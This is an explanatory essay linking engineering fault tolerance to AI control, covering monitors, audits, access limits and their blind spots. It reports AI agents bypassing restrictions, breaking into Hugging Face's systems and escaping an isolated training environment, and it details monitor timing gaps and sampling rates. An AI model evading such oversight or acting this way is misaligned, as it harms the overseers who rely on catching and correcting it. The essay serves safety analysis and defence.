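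A later study of taxis, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found compensation in one kind of behaviour but not in others. Researchers observed taxis on their way to an airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely. They did not go faster, though heavy traffic may have kept drivers from choosing their own speed. Their drivers also wore seat belts less often, but this may have been due more to the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars than to the brakes.

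Compensation can cancel some, all or more than all of a measure's benefit. Suppose engineers expect new brakes to prevent 10% of crashes if everyone drives as before, but crashes fall by only 6%. Compensation has then cancelled 40% of the expected benefit. If crashes stayed the same, it would have cancelled 100%, and if they rose, more than 100%.

Crash records from five American states suggest that drivers with anti-lock brakes often keep part of the safety benefit, even though they could cancel it by following more closely. On wet roads, the brakes reduced the risk of running into the car in front by about 32%. The risk of being hit from behind rose by about 30%, although that estimate is less certain. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver behind, so this increase need not come from careless driving. One driver's safety measure had moved the boundary of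 safe driving for another, much as the decisions of separate departments moved one another's boundaries at Zeebrugge.

People can become less careful when errors are easier to recover from, just as they can when margins are wider. Office workers who know their files are backed up every night will probably delete things more freely, which does little harm while the backups work. But if the backups have stopped without anyone noticing, the workers may lose more than they would have in an office that never had backups.

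## How engineers design for flaws that inspection cannot find

Engineers sometimes have to design for a fault that may already be present but that no available test would find. In several fields, they assume the fault exists and work out what the rest of the system must then do. These methods are decades old, and each works only under fairly strict conditions.

### A crack just too small to find

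For about the first fifty years of powered flight, designers mainly tried to make aircraft strong enough for the loads they expected. According to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a guide to US Air Force practice, two B-47 bombers designed this way broke up in separate accidents on 13 March 1958, and three more crashed during the investigations. None of the five had flown 2,500 hours. The B-47 was designed for high altitude, but crews had recently begun using it for violent manoeuvres near the ground, and the repeated loads had fatigued the metal. The Air Force began testing whole airframes under repeated loads and set a required fatigue life in flight hours and landings.

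In a safe-life approach, engineers estimate how long a part will last and retire it before then. This works if the part in the aircraft is as sound as the one they tested. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 lost a wing on a training flight, and both pilots died. The fitting on which the wing pivoted had a forging flaw close to a reinforcing rib. All the production inspections had missed the flaw.

Before letting other F-111s fly, engineers gave them the best inspections available and a cold proof test, in which they chilled the aircraft and loaded the structure on the ground. Cold steel is more brittle, so a dangerous crack should break the part during the test. A part that survives can't contain a crack large enough to have broken it, so the test puts an upper limit on the size of any crack that nobody has found.

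A scientific advisory board recommended that all future weapons systems use damage-tolerant design, and the Air Force adopted the idea in a 1972 standard. A more detailed specification followed in 1974, with requirements that depended partly on how easily staff could inspect each part.

In damage-tolerant design, the designer assumes that a new part already has a crack just too small for inspectors to find. The designer uses laboratory measurements of crack growth to estimate when the crack will become detectable and when it will reach the critical size at which the part breaks. Inspectors must check the part between those two times.

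Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical. Inspecting every 6,000 flights gives staff two chances to find it. If they independently have a 90% chance of finding it at each inspection, they will miss only 1% of such cracks. But if the crack grows twice as fast as the designer calculated, staff get only one chance and miss 10%. If it grows four times as fast, half the cracks become critical between inspections and staff miss 10% of the rest, for a total of 55%.

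The American rule for airliners is similar. Section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage-tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, requires an evaluation showing that the aircraft will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage throughout its operational life. A notice in the Federal Register (1998) describes two ways to address fatigue, damage-tolerance evaluation and safe-life evaluation.

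A structure with a backup part still needs inspection. Aircraft engineers call a structure fail-safe if a second member can carry the load when the first one breaks, which is closer to what other engineers call fault tolerance. In a history of the accidents that changed Air Force standards, John Lincoln writes that the loss of an F-4 in January 1973 proved that such a structure is fail-safe only if an inspection programme finds the broken member before the second one fails.

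Damage tolerance works because a hidden crack grows, and for a time inspectors can find it while the aircraft can still fly. If a part went straight from apparently sound to broken, no inspection schedule would help, and the designer would have to make the part strong enough that the crack stayed harmless for the life of the aircraft. A crack also doesn't behave differently when an inspection is due, whereas a dishonest employee might.

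### Parts that send conflicting messages

A faulty computer component, unlike a crack, can send different information to different parts of the system. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out the conditions under which the sound components can still act together. They described the components as generals of a Byzantine army camped around an enemy city, who can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

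If three computers receive the same input, two working computers can outvote a faulty one. The Byzantine generals problem is harder because the commander, who supplies the input, may be the traitor and may send different orders to different generals.

If one of three generals is a traitor, there is no solution. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B says he was told to retreat. A can't tell whether B is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A must attack. A must also attack if the commander is the traitor, because the two cases look the same to him. By the same reasoning, B must retreat if the commander told him to, whatever A says. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

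A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each of whom tells the other two what he received and then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant. That is a majority, so he attacks whatever the traitor says. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. He might tell two to attack and one to retreat, but once they share their orders, each has the same two attacks and one retreat, so they all attack.

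In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven and three require ten. To see why six aren't enough for two traitors, suppose a method existed that worked. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two of the six. A traitor among the three would control only two of the six, which the method can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments on this subject often go wrong, and refer readers to a rigorous proof of the three-general result.

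The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that he can tell when one is missing. The last assumption requires a limit on how long delivery can take, since otherwise the receiver wouldn't know how long to wait. Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. With them, three generals can cope with one traitor, because if the commander signs two different orders, the signatures prove that he is the traitor.

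The working parts can reach agreement without finding out which part is faulty, which makes the method attractive against faults that nobody can see. But it guarantees only agreement, so if the commander is a broken radar that reports nonsense, the computers will all use the same bad data. The number of messages also grows quickly. The last round alone takes 6 messages with four generals and one traitor, and 120 with seven generals and two traitors. The proof covers a system with up to f faulty parts, but engineers have to choose f, and the proof provides no way to estimate how many parts will be faulty.

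### People with keys

Banks and nuclear plants can rarely assign four people to every task, so they limit what any one employee can do, without needing to know who is dishonest. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends least privilege and separation of duties, along with monitoring and auditing employees' online activity. Least privilege means giving people only the access their job requires. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task between people, so that, for example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the accounts can't also approve its invoices. A two-person rule requires two people to act together.

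*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which such protections failed. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, the vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, who then helped them take £26 million. The rule protected the bank against one corrupt manager, but the thieves could put the same pressure on both.

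Some pairs of insiders conspire without any pressure. After death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, her security staff prepared mainly for an attack from outside. That October, two of her bodyguards killed her, one of whom was her favourite. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which conspiracies of insiders accounted for about 10% of the crimes, and guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

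Insiders can also study the protections. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A Russian nuclear institute had two radiation monitors in the hallway to its vault, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the American monitor, so staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there knew that the monitors were less likely to detect a theft on that day.

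Layers of protection can fail together even against people who know nothing about them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. The cameras for checking alarms remotely had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work.

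Some years earlier, tests had made security at Y-12 look better than it was. The company that guarded the site earned scores of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Investigators later found that its managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target.

A catalogue of failures can't show how often these rules work, since a thief who gives up because he would need a second key leaves no case to study. Bunn and Sagan still favour several layers of protection, which they think can make an insider's task very difficult. But their cases support Rasmussen's warning that such layers need special care from management.

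### Whether the checks fail together

A second check helps less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both checks. But if the second check misses half of the faults that got past the first, 5% get past both.

Software engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having several people write the same program separately. In this technique, called N-version programming, the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a form of it for its slats and flaps, with a system that ran two programs and disconnected if the two programs disagreed.

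*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

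Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes without copying one another. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that common faults may be more likely to survive testing.

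The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. It showed that the benefit of having several versions may be smaller than predicted by a calculation that assumes they fail independently, not that having several versions is useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what the researchers had done.

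Cost had always limited N-version programming, since ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and people have started experimenting with many versions again. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to measure how often language models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set of results, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate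 models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed together, whereas Kim and colleagues looked at cases where both models had already failed and checked whether they gave the same wrong answer. Identical wrong answers are particularly harmful when a developer relies on disagreement as a warning. For example, when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

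Later studies put the loss in terms of votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and estimated that their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reduced a panel of ten to about 3.5. In statistics, if the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is roughly

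n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about 4.8. The panel never reaches the equivalent of five independent judges, however many the developer adds. Choosing different models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two models that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

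A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models in the group may explain part of the gap, and a developer wouldn't necessarily know beforehand which model was best. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote discarded a correct answer on 14.1% of them. Sending work for review whenever any model gives a different answer would lose fewer correct answers, but it would require many more reviews.

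All of these studies measured unintentional mistakes. They give reason to doubt that models from different companies are independent checks, but they can't show whether misaligned models would fail together on purpose.

### What the designer must be able to limit

Damage tolerance, Byzantine agreement and insider controls all allow for a fault that nobody has identified. They work only if there is a limit on how fast a fault can do harm and how many faults occur at once, and if the checks do not all fail for the same reason.

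Limits on how fast harm develops can lapse without anyone noticing. Lincoln describes how the Air Force's training command dramatically changed the way it flew the T-38, a training jet, without telling the engineers responsible for maintenance. The inspection intervals stayed the same, and an aircraft failed. An inspector who misses a crack may find it next time, but some harms happen too fast for a second chance. Bunn and Sagan concede that little can be done about nuclear material once a thief has got it off the site, because it could be anywhere. A two-person rule at the vault therefore has to prevent the theft.

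The number of faults is easy to underestimate. An inspection interval calculated for one crack may be far too long for a structure with many, since small cracks can join up. The 1998 rule change in the Federal Register aimed to prevent any such widespread cracking during the aircraft's intended service life. *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, adds a limit of validity for the engineering data behind the maintenance programme. Security planners tend to be less cautious. Many nuclear sites plan for only a single insider, and in a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, no expert rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat. The problem is extreme for copies of one AI model, because if one copy is misaligned, the others probably are too.

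Independence is the hardest of these conditions to confirm. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion runs. A tester running one test every second would wait more than 300 years on average to see that happen. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

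Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately make failures independent by looking for ways several parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them. Inspectors who checked the F-111's wing fitting twice as often with the same instrument might still have missed the flaw beside the rib every time. The cold proof test was a better second check because it didn't require anyone to see the flaw.

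## What AI control assumes and what its measures do

The cold proof test kept weak F-111s from flying without anyone having to find the cracks. In AI control, developers attempt something similar with models whose misalignment may not show up in tests. They assume the model is misaligned and try to build a deployment that stays safe anyway.

### What counts as control

A measure counts as AI control only if it is meant to work even when the model is trying to defeat it. Asking a model to report its own mistakes could be useful, but it isn't a control measure, because a model working against the developer could leave out the mistakes that mattered.

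Control does not depend on how the model came to be misaligned. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about models that someone has secretly tampered with, presents control as a way to deploy a possibly compromised model safely. It compares control to zero-trust network security, which keeps checking whether a computer is entitled to access even when it is already inside the company's network. Likewise, passing tests before deployment does not earn a model lasting trust.

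Alignment training tries to change what a model tends to do, whereas control limits what happens if the training has failed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists alignment as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour so that staff can respond, and security measures, which limit what a model can reach. Monitoring and security measures can serve as control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also has a chapter on control, separate from the one on building trustworthy systems.

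Control also differs from detecting misalignment, which aims to find out what a model is like. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to do this: fixed tests, observation of the model in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. A control measure can succeed even if nobody knows what the model is like. If a monitor stops a payment to an unknown account, the money is safe whether the model misread an invoice or was trying to steal.

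Ordinary security uses many of the same tools, but often against different threats. Encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, protects them from thieves but not against a model already running with access to the company's files. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommend treating the model like an untrusted insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes that American government agencies do this formally, with rules on which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access and how to revoke it. That paper reserves the term "control measures" for whatever still prevents harm after a model has evaded both testing and monitoring, while *AI Integrity* uses the term more broadly to include monitoring.

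Control in Rasmussen's sense means closed-loop control, which a developer exercises by scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole AI companies, mapping the monitors, filters and human reviewers that supervise models used inside them. AI control also allows for the possibility that the model will interfere with the measurement.

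### Designing for an adversary

Treating a model as an adversary, whatever the developer believes about it, changes which weaknesses matter. Suppose an agent maintains a company's website, and one page in ten has no backup. If the agent accidentally deletes a page at random, there is a 10% chance that the page can't be recovered. An agent that meant to do damage, and knew which pages had no backup, would choose one of those every time. A designer might therefore accept the missing backups when planning only for accidents, but has to add them when planning for an adversary.

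Many safeguards built this way also protect against honest mistakes. For example, a limit on how many pages the agent can delete in an hour applies whatever its reason for deleting them.

The assumption also gives developers a different way to argue that a deployment is safe. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the blogger miclchen distinguishes inability arguments, that a model couldn't cause a given harm, from control arguments, that safeguards would prevent it. Inability arguments get harder to sustain as models improve. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, including one on Claude Opus 4.6, rely heavily on control arguments. According to miclchen, the reports analyse nine pathways to catastrophic harm and argue that monitoring and other safeguards give meaningful but incomplete assurance against each.

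But a control argument still depends on the claim that the model cannot defeat the safeguards. Control fails if the model is too capable for the measures around it, just as Byzantine agreement fails if there are too many traitors. The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Assuming that such a model is misaligned would not make the monitoring more reliable.

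Developers also don't apply the assumption equally strictly at every stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains broader access. This is practical, since a model shut in a test environment can't do customers' work, but it also means that OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour as the model gets more opportunities to do harm. The company reviews at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access, but that judgement rests partly on evidence of alignment that OpenAI would have to disregard if it strictly assumed the model was adversarial.

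### Three kinds of measure

Monitoring, auditing and restricted affordances (limits on a model's tools, permissions, data and network access) contribute to error tolerance in different ways. Auditing has two rows in the table because "untrusted-model auditing" can mean either reviewing an untrusted model's work or using an untrusted model as the reviewer.

| Measure | What it observes or prevents | What it depends on | Part of error tolerance |
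|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitoring | Observes actions, and often reasoning, during the work | A trusted checker that can recognise harm, and someone who acts on its alarms | Seeing, and stopping if the alarm comes in time |
| Auditing of an untrusted model | Observes a sample of its work | A sample the model can't predict, and reviewers able to judge it | Seeing, sometimes early enough to undo the harm |
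| Auditing by an untrusted model | Observes work that trusted reviewers can't cover or understand | A reviewing model that reports what it finds | Seeing |
| Restricted affordances | Prevents actions outside the permitted limits | Barriers the model can't get past or change | Limiting harm, and sometimes keeping it reversible |

None of these measures undoes harm by itself. *AI Integrity* points out that an organisation can decommission a compromised model once it detects malicious behaviour. Decommissioning prevents further harm, but it doesn't restore a deleted file or make a leaked one secret again. The organisation still needs backups, replaceable passwords and staff who know how to restore the files and change the passwords.

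### From single actions to whole sessions

OpenAI added control measures because its tests had missed failures in the long-running model. The failures appeared while staff were using the model in a limited, monitored trial, and OpenAI paused access. About two months before its July 2026 post on the episode, OpenAI had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

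Some safeguards judge each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. They can miss a violation that is split across several permitted actions. For example, a clerk who may approve payments of up to £1,000 can pay a £10,000 invoice in ten parts, and every payment will pass. Someone has to review the ten payments together to see that the clerk has exceeded the limit.

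OpenAI's new whole-session monitor can pause the work and alert the user if it finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The user then decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It had found that its models tended to lose track of instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. Some of the unwanted behaviour may therefore have come from forgetting rather than misalignment, and the monitor could be useful in either case.

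Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is reasonable evidence that the changes helped with known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones. The model also didn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in the replay. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but that finding depends on monitors and users noticing any circumvention that occurred.

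Leaving the decision to the user helps because the user knows the task and can often recognise a false alarm. But the user also wants the task finished, and someone whose project is due that afternoon has a reason to press "continue".

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing access and describing the episode candidly. He called AI control a fine part of defence in depth, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to get past their restrictions. He feared that developers would keep patching the latest failure while the underlying problem remained. The objection is strong against a developer that uses control in place of alignment. OpenAI had also changed the model's training, so the objection applies here only if that training fixed the cases OpenAI had seen but not their cause.

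### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI extended its monitoring and set deadlines for responding to alarms. According to OpenAI's post, when the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports this correctly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says a flagged process is "immediately halted" if the alert isn't confirmed as a false positive in that time, which makes the pause sound automatic rather than a duty of the teams.

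The difference matters because a team that is expected to pause an expensive training run can hesitate, argue or miss the alert. Still, the rule sets the right burden of proof. Staff should stop the activity if they are still unsure after half an hour, without having to show that the model is misaligned or has even done anything wrong.

The 30 minutes are also only part of the time that a harmful act may run. OpenAI has a separate aim of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring bringing up the activity, and the monitoring may not look at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the system as it stood in October. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains, an AI reviewer checked the company's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarised its earlier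 work to free up memory. OpenAI was moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. If a harmful act came just after a check, these targets would allow

30 minutes to the next check + 30 to the alert + 30 to decide = 90 minutes

before anyone had to pause the activity. That is fast enough to save a file with a month of backups, but much too slow for a secret that has reached a public website.

The response can be quicker. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October account, describes a September training run in which a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. One measure failed and another caught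 the failure, which is how defence in depth should work. This is a single case, though, and the account would not include any that the monitors missed.

### Who does the checking

Trusted monitoring depends on a checker that isn't a deliberate threat. People can fill this role, but they are too slow and expensive to read everything that thousands of agents do. A simple or well-understood model can read far more, but a model weak enough to trust may not be capable enough to understand what it reads.

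Developers deal with part of this problem by putting several checkers in sequence. Shah and colleagues recommend having a system that is cheap to run look at everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable systems that cost more to run. OpenAI's October system works this way. First, small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that still looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole case and can write and run its own code to examine the evidence.

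Higher layers are more capable, but the developer may have less reason to trust them. A small classifier can make mistakes but cannot plan, whereas an agent that can investigate another agent's work for many hours may be much like the agent it is investigating. Unless the developer has good grounds to consider the investigating agent trusted, using it is untrusted-model auditing in the second sense, with an untrusted model as the auditor. It can examine work that no trusted reviewer could follow, but the developer needs a reason to believe its report. Using a different model as the auditor offers less protection than it may appear to, because models often make the same mistakes.

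OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Casper and Mindermann warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report how capable and trustworthy the checking models are, what share of known bad behaviour they flag, and how often they raise false alarms. This information would help, but a model that flags most known bad behaviour may still miss unfamiliar kinds.

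Auditing in the first sense, where reviewers examine a sample of an untrusted model's work, can find some of what a monitor missed. For traffic that goes through its first layer, OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that raised no flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. Because the sample is random, the model can't tell which of its actions will be sampled. But most won't be, so this kind of audit is better at revealing a repeated problem than at stopping a single disastrous act.

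Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being informative, and Astra's reasoning was less informative than earlier models' reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning was "progressively diminishing", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

### Limiting what a model can reach

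Restricted affordances can work even if nobody is watching. An agent that translates manuals doesn't need access to the payroll system, though a human translator may need it to check her own pay. Without that access, the agent can't leak anyone's salary through error or malice. Shah and colleagues note that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than human employees, which lets developers set narrower limits on each one.

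OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. OpenAI then strengthened the isolation around code that models write and removed permissions that stayed open when nobody was using them. It arranged its networks so that a single breach would not give access to the internet or to other internal networks. By November it had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and it now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

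A restriction depends on a sound barrier and an accurate list of permissions. Exceptions tend to accumulate in busy companies because each one solves an immediate problem. For this reason, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers to report what models can do, whether they can widen their own access, and how much of the code they write goes into working systems without human review.

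That last question matters for recovery as well as prevention. If an agent can only propose a change, a person can reject it before it does harm. If the change takes effect at once but the company keeps the old version, staff can restore it later. If the agent can both change the live system and delete the old version, staff can neither block the change nor undo it. A developer can therefore lengthen the recovery window by limiting the agent's permissions, as the website in the earlier example could by holding posts for an hour.

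### The cost in usefulness

Every measure limits a model that may be well behaved. An agent without internet access can't look up the latest version of a program. Monitors interrupt honest work. OpenAI described the first version of its July safeguards as deliberately conservative. It has since been tuning them to interrupt less, and says this doesn't weaken the protection.

Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used computing equal to about 20% of the inference it monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). Even if all of a cluster's other work were monitored, monitoring would take only about a sixth of its capacity (20/120), so eWeek overstated the amount when it described OpenAI as dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute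 cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so the overall share can't be worked out from this figure.

The restrictions were more disruptive. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and in August a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after new controls arrived, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

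The restricted computing power didn't sit idle, which is encouraging for a company deciding whether it can afford control. The result is less encouraging for safety. The controls reduced use of the model that worried OpenAI most, but the replacement work ran on other models, so the safety benefit depends on how dangerous those models were and how closely people monitored them.

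## Whether AI control can do without seeing misalignment

AI control is meant to keep a deployment safe whether or not the model in it is misaligned. The argument that it can do so has five premises, and a developer might accept some of them for a particular deployment while doubting others:

1. Misalignment does harm only through actions.
2. Someone can see the harmful actions, or their effects, in time.
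3. Someone can stop the actions or undo the effects.
4. The checks hold even if the model chooses its actions with them in mind.
5. The organisation keeps the checks in force.

If all five are true of a deployment, it can be safe without anyone seeing the misalignment.

Premises 2 and 3 are close to Rasmussen's conditions that errors be observable and reversible, and premise 5 addresses his worry about drift. Premise 4 is an addition to his account, because the sailors and plant operators he wrote about weren't trying to cause an accident.

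If one of the premises is false, the deployment may still be safe, because the model may be aligned. But the company is then relying on alignment that it couldn't confirm. Premise 2 is also slightly stricter than necessary, since nobody has to watch for actions that the agent's access limits already prevent.

Premise 1 looks true almost by definition, since a model that produces no output can't hurt anyone, but "actions" then has to include leaving out a warning, doing deliberately poor work, giving bad advice and much else. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, suggests that staff at an AI company may have long conversations about alignment with the company's own models, and that the models could gain influence this way without typical control schemes capturing it. A commenter replied that control could also cover this by studying whether models were leading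 people astray. Kulveit doubted that this would be easy to evaluate. Counting words and omissions as actions keeps premise 1 true but makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because so much of what has to be watched looks like ordinary work.

### Four cases

The premises hold better for some kinds of harm than for others. The table applies them to four cases: an agent damages a system that has backups, sends confidential data outside the organisation, makes research results subtly worse, or produces flawed work that the company uses to build its next model.

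| Premise | Damage to a backed-up system | Confidential data sent outside | Research made subtly worse | Flawed work used in the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm only through actions | Holds | Holds | Holds if poor work counts as an action | Holds if poor work counts as an action |
| 2. Seen in time | Usually | Often only after the data has gone | Doubtful | Doubtful, perhaps only once the new model is in use |
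| 3. Stopped or undone | Yes, from a backup | Stopped, but rarely undone | Yes, if someone finds the fault | Partly, at great expense |
| 4. Holds against an adversary | If the agent can't reach the backups or logs | If the checks cover every route out | Weak, because reviewers miss some kinds of fault | Weakest, because the flawed work may include the checks |
| 5. Kept in force | Fairly cheap | Slows useful work | Needs scarce experts | Delays the next release |

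A system with backups is the easiest case. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a similar episode. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its devices so that it can install security updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. A misaligned agent might have deleted the same logs without being asked, and in either case staff could restore them from a backup stored elsewhere.

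Investigators need logs to find out what else has happened, so an agent that deletes them makes premise 2 less likely to hold for all its other actions. According to TechInformed, the agencies recommend requiring a person's approval before logs are deleted and before other actions that are hard to reverse, such as system resets. With these precautions, premise 4 is the one most at risk, because an adversarial agent could attack the backups themselves. The company therefore has to keep the agent from accessing the means of recovery.

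Premise 3 is harder to meet for confidential data, because staff can rarely undo a leak. They have to stop the transfer before it finishes, so premise 2 requires them to see the attempt and not just the result. A 2-gigabyte customer file takes less than three minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The targets OpenAI set in 2026 would have allowed up to 90 minutes before anyone had to pause the activity.

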